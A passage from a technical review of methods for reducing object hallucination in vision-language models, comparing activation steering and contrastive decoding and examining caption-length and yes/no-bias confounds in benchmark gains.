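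Liu and colleagues found that the textual vector lowered the average attention from generated words to other text and raised their attention to image tokens. An edit derived from captions could thus increase the model's use of the image, which would contradict the independence claim even though the edit is applied in the backbone.

Caption length complicates this result too. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the proportion of image tokens in the sequence falls as the model writes more. Because attention weights sum to one and words early in a caption have less text to attend to, a shorter caption can have higher average attention to the image even if steering changes nothing at any given word. The comparison therefore needs to use the same words at the same positions. Even then, more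 attention to image tokens does not establish that the model extracts the right information from them. Swapping the image would test this more directly.

### The margin against stopping

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, re-examined VTI with the caption held fixed. As they increased the steering strength step by step, hallucination and caption length fell together. They then asked whether the vector acts directly on the decision to stop.

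A language model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-text token, which competes with all other tokens at every step. The end-of-text margin is

e_t = (highest score of any other token at step t) − (score of the end-of-text token at step t)

When the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a procedure called greedy decoding, the caption ends as soon as e_t becomes negative.

Zhang and colleagues fed the steered and unsteered models the same caption word by word, a technique called teacher forcing, and recorded this margin at each step. If each model had written its own caption, the steered one might have stopped earlier merely because it had written something different. The margin was consistently lower with VTI. In an invented example, the unsteered margin after the third sentence of a kitchen description is 0.8, and the model goes on to mention a fork. If steering lowers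 the margin by 1.0, it becomes −0.2 and the caption ends before the fork is mentioned.

This is good evidence that VTI encourages stopping directly, since the preceding words are identical. Zhang and colleagues argue that VTI reduces hallucination by ending captions early rather than by correcting their content. The margin alone cannot support that, because VTI could do both. The test also leaves the image in place. If VTI lowered the margin by the same amount for a crowded street and a grey rectangle, the stopping effect would be independent of the image. If it lowered the margin mainly after the caption had covered the visible objects, stopping earlier would be partly a sensible response to the image.

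### Removing a subspace from the weights

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from similar caption pairs but leaves caption length almost unchanged. It removes a few directions that the backbone would otherwise add to its hidden states, rather than adding a vector.

The algorithm takes images with a truthful and a hallucinated description each. GPT-3.5 produced the hallucinated version by replacing real objects with likely but absent ones. At a given backbone layer, Nullu averages the hidden states of each description over its tokens and collects the differences in a matrix with one row per pair:

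E = X(hallucinated) − X(truthful)

A singular value decomposition of E finds the directions along which the two kinds of description differ most. Nullu keeps the top k of these as the columns of a matrix V, and calls the space they span the HalluSpace. It then replaces the weights W of the layer's feed-forward network with

W′ = (I − VVᵀ) W

The factor in brackets is a projection that deletes any component along the directions in V. If the network would have produced f, it now produces f − V(Vᵀf). For LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues use k = 4 and edit layers 16 to 32. The change is permanent, so it adds no computation at run time, but it affects the activations the same way as subtracting those components during every run.

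Nullu subtracts more from f when f has a larger component in the HalluSpace, and nothing when it has none, whereas a fixed vector αd has the same size for every image. So although Nullu's edit is in the backbone and derives from text, its effect could still vary with the image.

Yang and colleagues converted the space's directions into words to find out what it contains. The words included "notable", "nearby", "background", "left" and "middle". Several of these were also frequent in captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for heavily distorted images, where it had to rely on its language prior. Nullu made such words rarer in the captions, as did contrastive decoding, which compares output scores for a clear and a distorted image. Yang and colleagues conclude that Nullu suppresses the language prior.

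The wording of the captions also suggests a more specific explanation. LLaVA-1.5 often moves from the main subject of a picture to secondary objects with phrases such as "in the background", and many invented objects appear there. In one of the paper's examples, a painting of a dog in Renaissance dress, the unedited model adds a dining table in the background, then a bowl and a clock. The edited model compares the dog to the Mona Lisa and correctly describes mountains and a river in the background, though a model that has recognised the Mona Lisa could supply that landscape from memory.

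Another check in the paper is nearly circular. For 100 captions that Nullu had corrected, Yang and colleagues took the difference between the unedited and edited models' features and measured how much of it lay in the HalluSpace. The share was about ten times the share for random vectors, which they read as evidence that the space represents hallucination. But the edit deletes components in this same space, so the features would differ along it whatever the space represented.

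Nullu lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 19.5 to 15.2 on captions capped at 64 tokens. Both scores were obtained with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions at each step. The cap makes it less likely that the drop came from captions ending early. Yang and colleagues also found lower hallucination rates than in the unedited model at longer token limits.

The POPE results for MiniGPT-4, one of the other models in the study, are less favourable. On randomly sampled questions, the edit raised accuracy from 64.3 to 77.2 percent, but the share of present objects that the model correctly identified fell from 97.1 to 78.5 percent. The signal detection measure of sensitivity, d′, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose only from 1.42 to 1.49, so almost all of the 13-point gain in accuracy came from the model answering "no" more often.

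### A different choice of words

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that Nullu does not shorten captions, and looked at its vocabulary instead. They plotted how often each generated token occurred against its frequency rank, both on logarithmic scales. Ordinary text gives a roughly straight falling line (Zipf's law). Nullu's curve was flatter than the unedited model's and higher at the rare end, so common words made up less of its text and rare words made up more.

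They treat this shift as a side effect that might increase the risk of hallucination. Better descriptions could equally have caused it, since replacing "background" and "nearby" with what is in the picture would also flatten the curve. The frequencies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The shift does create a problem for CHAIR, which only checks for objects from a fixed list of 80 types. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, captions produced with Nullu include a nonexistent second ball on a football field, the wrong text on a jersey and the wrong time on a clock. CHAIR would count none of these errors, because a ball and a clock are present and jersey text is not an object type. An edit that replaces vague mentions of chairs and tables with specific claims about names, numbers and writing can therefore lower the CHAIR score without making the captions more accurate.

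### Separating hallucination from the rest

Zhang and colleagues blame both changes, in length and in word choice, on the way methods construct their vectors. If h(V) is the hidden state with the original image and h(Ṽ) the state with a randomly damaged one, they write the steering vector as

d = h(V) − h(Ṽ) = Δ_hall + Δ_non-hall

The first part contains whatever relates to hallucination, and the second contains everything else that changes when the image is damaged, such as the model's tendency to stop or to prefer certain words. Adding d changes both. Random damage gives no control over the proportions of the two parts, so Zhang and colleagues propose learning a perturbation that maximizes the first and minimizes the second.

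The diagnosis fits VTI's visual vector, which comes from randomly masked images, but not VTI's textual vector or Nullu, which both come from pairs of captions with the image unchanged. These two could plausibly be mixtures as well, as VTI's unequal caption pair illustrates, but random image damage cannot be the cause.

Their repair, called MESA, trains a small two-layer network that changes the image tokens just after the connector. The network's task is to make the model's output resemble what it would be if the image were noisy, masked, blurred, cut up like a jigsaw or missing altogether. Two loss terms guide the training:

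- **The hallucination term** pulls the output towards those damaged-image predictions, over the 50 most probable tokens.
- **The preservation term** keeps the output close to the original predictions, but leaves out the few most probable tokens so that they can change freely.

MESA then runs the model with and without this learned perturbation, subtracts the perturbed hidden states from the original ones, and keeps the first principal direction at each layer. At run time it adds these directions to the hidden states of generated tokens in all backbone layers. The vector is thus one of those built by comparing the model with and without an image, although it is applied to text tokens.

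In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation on 1,000 MSCOCO images, MESA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.8 to 31.0 and CHAIR-I from 13.4 to 8.6. Recall fell from 77.7 to 75.8 and mean caption length from 98.7 to 93.5. On Qwen-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 38.7 to 29.0, recall stayed at 72.7, and the captions became slightly longer. The end-of-text margin and word-frequency curve stayed close to those of the unsteered model.

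The Qwen-VL result is the clearest sign in this group of studies that an edit in the backbone can reduce invented objects without shortening captions or dropping real objects. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures how many of an image's annotated objects a description covers, MESA outperforms VTI almost entirely on coverage. The CHAIR score fell from 10.6 unsteered to 6.4 with MESA and 6.7 with VTI, while coverage fell from 50.9 to 50.4 with MESA and 47.6 with VTI.

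It is less clear that the two-part split explains this success. When Zhang and colleagues trained the perturbation with the hallucination term alone, captions grew longer, to 104.4 on average, and CHAIR-S fell only to 46.4. With the preservation term alone, CHAIR-S fell to 41.6 and captions shrank to 93.8, almost exactly their length under the full method. So the term meant to protect the model's normal behaviour gave shorter captions and reduced hallucination more than the term designed to reduce it. If the two terms isolated the two parts of the vector, one would expect the opposite on both counts.

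MESA can also shorten captions. Its main results use greedy decoding, but when Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens at random in five different ways, MESA's captions were 8 to 11 percent shorter than the unsteered ones and recall fell by 0.9 to 4.2 points. In the paper that introduced VTI, the method shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 8 percent.

### Is the shortening large enough?

Stopping early can help only if errors come late, and they generally do. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found more hallucination at higher length limits, mostly near the end of responses, and suggested cutting responses short. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) plotted where objects occur in captions and found that real objects become less frequent towards the end, while hallucinated ones become more frequent.

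Two studies of unsteered LLaVA-1.5 give a rough estimate of how much caption length could contribute. Both used greedy decoding and asked for a detailed description. CHAIR-S was 20.4 in Yang and colleagues' study, which capped captions at 64 tokens, and 48.8 in Zhang and colleagues' study, where captions had a mean length of 98.7. A 64-token cap leaves about 50 words, judging by *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), where captions under that cap averaged 49.5. CHAIR-S therefore rises by about 0.6 points per additional word, or about 0.8 points per token if the published mean lengths count tokens instead of words.

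The table applies these two slopes to LLaVA-1.5.

| Edit | Reduction in mean length | Reduction in CHAIR-S | Reduction expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, vision only (Liu and colleagues) | 8.8 | 7.8 | 5 to 7 |
| VTI, text only (Liu and colleagues) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6 to 8 |
| VTI, both (Liu and colleagues) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 5 to 7 |
| VTI (Zhang and colleagues) | 18.4 | 8.1 | 11 to 15 |
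| Nullu (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 1 |
| MESA (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.2 | 17.8 | 3 to 4 |

Shorter captions could account for more than half of the gain from either of VTI's two edits alone, less than half of the gain from the combined edit in the original paper, and only a small part of the gains from Nullu and MESA. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun of VTI, the shortening is more than large enough to explain the whole gain. The two evaluations of VTI used different decoding procedures (Liu and colleagues used beam search) and perhaps different steering strengths. Liu and colleagues chose α and β for this benchmark to keep caption lengths similar, so their figures show VTI at a favourable setting.

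The slopes are crude because the true relationship is surely not a straight line. CHAIR-S counts a caption only once, however many invented objects it contains, so cutting the end of a caption doesn't lower the score if an earlier error remains. Length also predicts hallucination poorly when the method changes. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts early and late layers, produced slightly shorter captions than the unsteered model but raised CHAIR-S from 51.0 to 57.0. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a retrained LLaVA-NeXT model hallucinated less at 80 percent of the maximum length than the original did at 40 percent. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) argues that hallucination depends on the preceding context rather than on length itself, because changing the image or the text so far moved hallucinations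 to earlier positions.

CHAIR-I provides a second check. It is a share of the objects mentioned, so a method that only reduces how many objects are mentioned should lower CHAIR-S much more than CHAIR-I. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this pattern. Its basic method, which adds a fixed vector only when the hidden state looks risky, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by 40 percent, from 53.0 to 32.0, but its CHAIR-I by only 7 percent, from 15.3 to 14.3. By contrast, VTI's own figures show similar reductions in both, 30 percent in CHAIR-S and 27 percent in CHAIR-I. The check is imperfect because cutting off the least reliable part of a caption also lowers CHAIR-I.

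Liu and colleagues anticipated the objection that steering works by shortening captions. They call generating less a "straightforward, though unremarkable" way to reduce hallucination, and reply that combining the two vectors achieves similar reductions without shortening. The combined captions are still 8 percent shorter than unsteered ones, but the comparison with each vector alone supports the reply. Adding the visual vector to the textual one lowers CHAIR-S from 41.0 to 35.8 without further shortening, as mean length rises from 92.2 to 93.8. On InstructBLIP, it lowers CHAIR-S by 5.3 points and raises mean length by 7.1.

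Giving steered and unsteered captions the same token limit does not remove the confound of caption length. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, editing individual attention heads cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words. To check for a length effect, the paper compared steered and unsteered captions under a 64-token limit. CHAIR-S still fell from 0.280 to 0.215, and the paper concludes that shorter output cannot explain the whole reduction. But under that limit the steered captions averaged 27.9 words and the unsteered ones 49.5, so shorter output could still explain all of it. The comparison needs captions of similar actual length.

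Caption length cannot explain VTI's gains on POPE's yes/no questions. Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 76.0 to 82.6 percent. The model correctly answered "yes" for 80.0 percent of present objects, up from 76.8 percent, and its rate of wrongly answering "yes" for absent objects fell from about 24 to 15 percent. A constant shift in the yes/no margin would have moved both rates in the same direction. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, however, the rate of "yes" answers for present objects fell from 89.5 to 78.3 percent, so much of the accuracy gain there may have come from a greater tendency to answer "no". The unsteered model evidently started with a different balance of "yes" and "no" answers in the two studies, and VTI's effect on that balance differed accordingly.

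The encoder edit remains the hardest part of VTI to interpret. On its own, it shortened captions by 9 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and 10 percent on InstructBLIP, although it does not directly change the backbone's hidden states. The backbone reads the altered image features at every step, including when it chooses between another sentence and the end-of-text token. A vector in the encoder can therefore act by making the model stop sooner, as a vector in the backbone can. Applying Zhang and colleagues' teacher-forcing test to the visual vector alone, and repeating it with swapped photographs, would measure how much of the vector's effect comes from making the model stop sooner.

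## Contrastive decoding and the shift of the yes/no threshold

Contrastive decoding leaves the hidden states alone and edits the model's output scores. At every step the model runs twice, once on the normal input and once on a degraded one, such as the same photograph covered in noise. If z is a token's score in the normal run and z* its score in the degraded run, the new score is

(1 + α)z − αz* = z + α(z − z*)

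where α sets the strength and is usually 1. The method began with text-only models, where the second run used a weaker model, as Bendre and colleagues recount.

The visual version assumes that a word supported by the photograph will lose score when the photograph is degraded, while a word that comes from the language prior will keep its score. *MAD* (2026) states the idea in these terms, and *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a picture of a black banana. As noise was added, "black" became less probable and the model favoured "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the scores from the noisy picture should therefore suppress "yellow" and keep "black".

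On a yes/no question, the same formula applies to the margin. Let m be the normal margin and m* the degraded one. The model now answers "yes" when (1 + α)m − αm* is positive, which is the same as

m > α/(1 + α) · m*

Contrastive decoding thus replaces the usual threshold of zero with one proportional to the degraded margin. Suppose a noised image of a kitchen gives a margin of 2 for "Is there a fork?", because kitchens usually have forks. With α = 1, the threshold rises to 1, so the model correctly answers "no" for the original image of the forkless kitchen, which has a margin of 0.4. If the noise instead makes the model answer "no", with a margin of −1, the threshold falls to −0.5 and the wrong "yes" for the original image becomes firmer. The method can therefore remove or add hallucinations on such questions, depending on the degraded margin.

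### Three ways to degrade the second run

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the method of Leng and colleagues, mixes the photograph v with random noise ε:

v* = √ā · v + √(1 − ā) · ε

A smaller ā leaves less of the photograph in the noisy image. Leng and colleagues found that noisy images led models to hallucinate more objects that are common in MSCOCO or that often appear with the objects in the picture.

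Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the image unchanged but distorts the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) puts a misleading role before the question, such as "You are a confused object detector". Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves both the image and the prompt unchanged. It ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive in the backbone's early layers, discards the highest-ranked ones, and runs the remaining layers on the few that are left. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, describes all three with the formula above.

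All three also use a plausibility constraint, because subtraction alone can promote nonsense. A token that is unlikely in the normal run but even less likely in the degraded run gains score from the contrast. The constraint discards every token whose probability in the normal run is less than β times that of the most probable token:

keep y only if p(y) ≥ β · max p

With the usual β of 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely answer to a yes/no question when the other is more than ten times as probable, meaning the margin is beyond ±2.3. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 assigns 8.8 percent to "yes" and 91.2 percent to "no" when asked about a cell phone that is not there. Sampling from these probabilities gives a wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes", so the answer is always "no". The contrast plays no part in this correction, and the constraint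 does not use the degraded run.

### What the original results contain

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised POPE accuracy by up to 5.8 points over a baseline that sampled each answer from the model's probabilities. For LLaVA-1.5 on randomly sampled MSCOCO questions, accuracy rose from 83.3 to 87.7 percent. In a supplementary table, they reported 87.1 percent for greedy decoding without VCD. Most of the gain was therefore available by always picking the likelier answer.

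In the same table, VCD with greedy decoding raised accuracy from 87.1 to 88.5 percent. Precision fell from 97.3 to 91.8 percent, and recall rose from 76.3 to 84.6 percent. These figures imply that the model wrongly affirmed about 2.1 percent of absent objects without VCD and 7.6 percent with it. VCD was designed to reduce object hallucination, but it more than tripled the rate on this test. Accuracy still rose because the model also found more of the objects that were present. The sensitivity d′ fell from 2.75 to 2.45, so the added "yes" answers seem to come from a lower threshold rather than better separation of present and absent objects.

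InstructBLIP behaved differently. Its recall stayed at 79 percent under VCD while its precision rose from 81.7 to 88.6 percent, so it gave fewer wrong "yes" answers. That comparison used the sampling baseline, so it mixes the effect of the contrast with that of the constraint. Still, it suggests that the direction of the shift can vary with the model.

The supplement also varied α, the strength of the contrast, and β, the strength of the constraint, separately on MME, a benchmark that includes questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The score on those questions hardly changed as α rose from 0.25 to 1, staying between 578 and 592. It rose from 577 to 635 when β increased from 0 to 0.5. The runs varied by up to 36 points, so small differences mean little, but β apparently did affect the score.

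### Matching the gains with a request for "yes"

Yin and colleagues found that VCD and SID make LLaVA-1.5 answer "yes" more often because the degraded run is biased towards "no", and subtracting it reverses that bias. In one of their examples, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As noise increased, it counted three, then two, then none. The noise made the model miss fruit rather than hallucinate any, and the model still answered four with VCD.

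If the gains on POPE came from extra "yes" answers, any crude way of producing more of them should produce similar gains. Yin and colleagues tested two such methods. One adds a sentence to the prompt asking the model to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the output layer so that the model answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives their results, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO with greedy decoding.

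| Edit | Random: accuracy | Random: "yes" | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 82.3 | 47.9 |
| Request for "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Altered output layer | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

The altered output layer beats VCD on both question sets. The request for "yes" scores slightly below SID on the random questions here, but on the 13B version of the model it reached 90.2 percent, compared with 89.2 for VCD. VCD lowers accuracy when a model already says "yes" too often. On adversarial questions from GQA, another of POPE's image sources, it raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

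Yin and colleagues tested the plausibility constraint without any contrast under sampling, and they conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the gain. Their figures only partly support this. On random MSCOCO questions, sampling scored 83.6 percent, the constraint alone 85.4 and VCD 87.8, so the constraint explains less than half of the improvement. The share of "yes" answers stayed at 39.8 percent with the constraint but rose to 46.4 with VCD, which suggests that the rest of the improvement came from the shift toward "yes". On adversarial questions, the constraint alone scored 81.8 percent, slightly higher than VCD's 81.1.

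However, VCD could be correcting particular errors and still get the same score as a request for "yes", so equal scores don't prove that the two work the same way. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking at how the shift varies from question to question.

### Does the shift follow the hallucinations?

Bendre and colleagues did this for 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with α = 1. They ran each question through the normal and degraded versions of the model. At each layer, they read the yes/no margin with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to an earlier hidden state. Contrastive decoding adds the difference between the two margins.

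They then took only the model's "yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were right and about 260 were hallucinations. The selectivity AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen right answer.

| Method | Selectivity AUC | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
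| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance, and VCD strengthened the model's preference for almost every hallucinated answer. ICD mostly shifted the model toward the correct answer, but the median margin on these questions was 3.16, so a shift of 0.17 changes few answers.

The model already contained the information needed for a good correction. A linear probe could detect from layer 8 onwards whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958, and a second probe could identify hallucinations from layer 12. VCD's average shift on the hallucinations stayed near zero over those layers, peaked at 17.9 in layer 19, and had mostly disappeared by the output. Bendre and colleagues are rightly careful about this timing, because each layer adds to the same hidden state and a late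 change can still carry information from earlier layers. The selectivity of the final shift is better evidence than its timing.

The earlier sensitivity check, which added an artificial selective shift, matters most for VCD because VCD's AUC is so close to chance. VCD's shift has an average size of 3.64, and the test detected an added selective component of only 0.15.

The other control replaced the contrast with one constant for every image and question. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.86 percent accuracy, compared with 85.49 for greedy decoding, 85.04 for VCD and ICD, and 85.89 for SID. This comparison slightly favors the constant, since Bendre and colleagues picked the best value on the same questions. The stricter test described earlier replaces each method's shifts with their average, which removes the variation that alone could carry information about the image. It raised VCD to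 86.48 percent and SID to 86.43, and lowered ICD only to 84.93.

The best constant is positive because the model said "yes" to only 41 percent of questions, although the object was present for half of them. Higher accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from more "yes" answers, including more hallucinated ones, so POPE accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination for a model that initially says "yes" too rarely.

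These results are less clear for SID than for VCD. SID pushed both groups towards "yes", and a constant change to the threshold could correct for that common push. A difference of 1.5 between present and absent objects, about half the median margin, would remain. Bendre and colleagues nevertheless dismiss SID's AUC of 0.691 because of the common push. They also point out that hallucination explains less than 3 percent of the variance in SID's shift, but that share is bound to be small when only 7 percent of the "yes" answers are hallucinations.

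A better reason to doubt that SID is selective is that the shift, m − m*, tends to be larger where the normal margin m is larger, and right answers probably have larger normal margins than hallucinated ones. If the degraded margin m* were the same for every question, the shift would rank the questions exactly as the normal margin does, and SID would look selective without adding anything. Comparing the AUC of the contrastive margin with that of the normal margin, over all questions, would show whether SID adds something.

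### Why the presence signal cancels

Write the normal margin as m = b + s, where s is the part that depends on whether the object is in the picture and b is everything else. With α = 1, the shift is

(b − b*) + (s − s*)

If the degraded run still detects the object, s* is close to s and the second bracket is close to zero, which leaves almost only the difference in general bias. ICD fits this account well, because its degraded run receives the same photograph and a probe on that run still detects object presence with an AUC of 0.940.

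The account is incomplete for VCD and SID. Bendre and colleagues write that every degraded run encodes presence almost as well as the normal one, but their figures for VCD and SID are 0.777 and 0.799, well below the normal run's. Some of the presence signal should therefore survive the subtraction, yet VCD's shift was almost as large for hallucinations as for right answers.

A possible explanation is that many hallucinations also come from the image. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined wrong "yes" answers by LLaVA-1.5-7B to adversarial questions. For each one, they masked the object in the picture that drew the most attention, such as a motorcycle when the question asked about a bicycle. In 136 matched cases, this corrected 23.5 percent of the hallucinations, while masking an empty region of the same size corrected 2.2 percent. In the cases corrected by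 masking the object, the model had used the picture but misread it.

Noise hides the motorcycle as effectively as it would hide a real bicycle, so in both cases the margin drops and subtracting the noisy run pushes the answer towards "yes" by a similar amount. The assumption that hallucinated words keep their score when the image is removed would then fail for these errors. Nobody seems to have tested this on the questions where VCD went wrong, but it would account for the nearly equal shifts of 3.32 and 3.60. It also counts against attributing every hallucination to the language prior.

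In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the assumption holds for captions. They set the image features to zero and recorded how much each word's log-probability dropped. On 50 images, this drop identified hallucinated words only weakly, with an AUC of 0.588. They report that it outperforms the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, which scored 0.380. But reversing the entropy ranking gives 0.620, so entropy was at least as informative.

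### Captions and the constraint

Open-ended description is a fairer test of contrastive decoding than yes/no questions, because it has no single threshold to shift. Bendre and colleagues compared five ways of producing detailed captions for 500 MSCOCO images. The table shows CHAIR-S at the usual β of 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
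| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding is best for every model. On the two newer models, the constraint alone beats both contrastive methods by about 3.5 to 6 points, so the contrast seems to undo part of the constraint's benefit. Only SID on LLaVA-1.5 beats the constraint alone, and its lead of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error of about 2 points for 500 captions. Yin and colleagues tested the contrast with greedy decoding, where the constraint cannot help. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S rose from 21.6 to 25.4 with VCD and to 24.9 with SID.

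Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's score differences with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread, keeping the constraint. CHAIR-S was 51.4 with the noise and 57.2 with VCD, so VCD's particular pattern of score differences isn't responsible for any improvement. The result isn't evidence that noise reduces hallucination, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.38, which makes this run little more than sampling with the constraint, and that scored 53.4. SID and its matching noise effectively tied, at 51.8 and 51.5.

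In a further test of the object words that ended up in the captions, the contrast had raised the scores of hallucinated ones more often than it had lowered them, for all three methods and all three models. This selection is biased, because a word whose score goes up is more likely to end up in the caption. The appendix avoids this bias by including all objects among the ten most likely words at each step. There, VCD and ICD had almost the same effect on real and hallucinated objects.

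SID's average adjustment favoured real objects over hallucinated ones by 0.70 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.34 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 on InternVL3. Bendre and colleagues count only LLaVA-1.5 as showing the intended pattern, since on the other two models SID raised the scores of most objects of both kinds. But adding the same amount to every word's score does not change the words' probabilities, so only the difference between real and hallucinated objects matters. Their claim that the adjustment carries no hallucination signal is therefore too strong for SID, which carries a modest signal, although it did not lead to clearly better captions.

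### Replies and refinements

Few defenders have answered these criticisms directly. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still presents contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) accepts the finding of Yin and colleagues and extends it to questions where the model may decline to answer. Permission to abstain also affects the degraded run's output, and subtracting that effect turns abstentions the model had already formed into wrong answers. As with "no", the contrast suppresses whatever response the degraded run favours, even if it is correct.

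Li, Wang and colleagues come closest to defending contrastive decoding, although they cite neither critique. They argue that earlier methods degrade the wrong thing. Their method, VEGD, uses six attention heads to find the part of the image that matters for the question and masks only that part in the second run. It also steers attention towards that part in the last seven layers of both runs, so it edits the backbone's internal processing as well as its output.

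With VEGD, LLaVA-1.5's precision on POPE's MSCOCO questions rose from 77.4 to 86.3 percent, while recall fell by only about one point, judging by the published F1. In captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0 to 48.4, but recall rose from 71.1 to 78.6 and the captions grew slightly longer, so the improvement clearly didn't come from naming fewer objects.

But the baseline again samples at random, and VEGD makes sampling much less random. When the two runs give similar predictions, it does not subtract at all. It adds the scores:

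z + 3z*

If z* is close to z, this is about 4z, which is equivalent to sampling at a quarter of the temperature, so the most likely token is chosen far more often. VEGD also sets β to 0.4, which discards any token less than 40 percent as probable as the most likely one. Much of the improvement could therefore come from sampling that is close to greedy decoding. On Qwen2.5-VL, VEGD lowered CHAIR-S from 31.2 to 26.2. Greedy decoding alone lowered it from 31.2 to 22.8 in the study by Bendre and colleagues, which allowed longer captions. Comparing VEGD with greedy decoding and with a constant shift would show what the located evidence contributes.

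Zhao and colleagues compared their method, which penalises words whose probability barely depends on the image, with a stronger baseline, beam search on LLaVA-1.5. The method raised accuracy on random POPE questions from 86.7 to 89.0 percent but lowered it on adversarial ones from 83.6 to 82.6 percent. Recall rose by six points in both cases, and the rate of wrong "yes" answers on the adversarial questions nearly doubled, from about 9 to 17 percent, which again fits a lower threshold for answering "yes". VCD, ICD and SID all scored below beam search in the same tests.

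### What carries over to activation steering

The layer analysis by Bendre and colleagues covers one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one benchmark, and they say that larger models may differ. The caption results extend to two newer models. The evidence against VCD is stronger than that against SID.

The finding may not transfer to edits of hidden states. Contrastive decoding combines two finished sets of scores, and no layer processes the result. A vector added at layer 10 passes through all later layers, which can respond to it differently depending on what is in the picture. Steering vectors built from the difference between hidden states in runs with and without the image could therefore work better than subtracting scores. They could also have the same problem if that difference is mostly a general push towards one answer.

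Contrastive decoding also fits the independence claim less well than the comparison with a constant suggests. VCD's shift is large with a clear photograph, but it would be close to zero if the photograph were already pure noise, because the two runs would be nearly identical. The shift therefore requires an image, but it is about the same whether or not the object is there. Vector C in the earlier kitchen example behaves the same way, with the opposite sign.

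## Vectors taken from the difference between seeing an image and not seeing it

Contrastive decoding subtracts two sets of output scores. A related group of methods subtracts two sets of hidden states instead, and adds the difference while the model writes. One runs the model on the same text with the photograph and without it, and computes

d(v) = h(v, text) − h(∅, text)

where v is the photograph and ∅ stands for a missing, masked or noisy image.

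For the kitchen photograph, d(v) might contain the oven, the sink and the bowl. It will also contain whatever any photograph adds, such as a readiness to describe a scene instead of pointing out that there isn't one. One can separate the two parts:

d(v) = d̄ + r(v)

Here d̄ is the average over many photographs, and r(v) is the part specific to this one. Only r(v) can encode that this kitchen has a bowl and no fork. Averaging over images leaves only d̄, which is the same whether or not a kitchen has a fork. A method that does this can therefore improve the use of the image only indirectly, by changing what later layers take from the image tokens.

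### Fading visual information

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, introduced Visual Information Steering with Token-logit Augmentation (VISTA), which computes a new vector for each image and so keeps r(v). They motivate it with an analysis of how the rankings of words change as a model generates a caption. LLaVA-1.5 described 500 MSCOCO images, and GPT-4o sorted the relevant words into three groups: words used correctly in the caption, words for visible things that the caption left out, and words in the caption for things not in the image. At each generation step and layer, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to record where each word ranked in the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

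Words for things in the image fell in rank over the course of a caption, while words for things not in the image rose. Li and colleagues call this gradual visual information loss, and suggest that the language prior builds up in the hidden states and dilutes the information from the image. Words for things that were visible but not mentioned ranked around 5,000, which they take as a sign that the model detects more than it includes in the caption.

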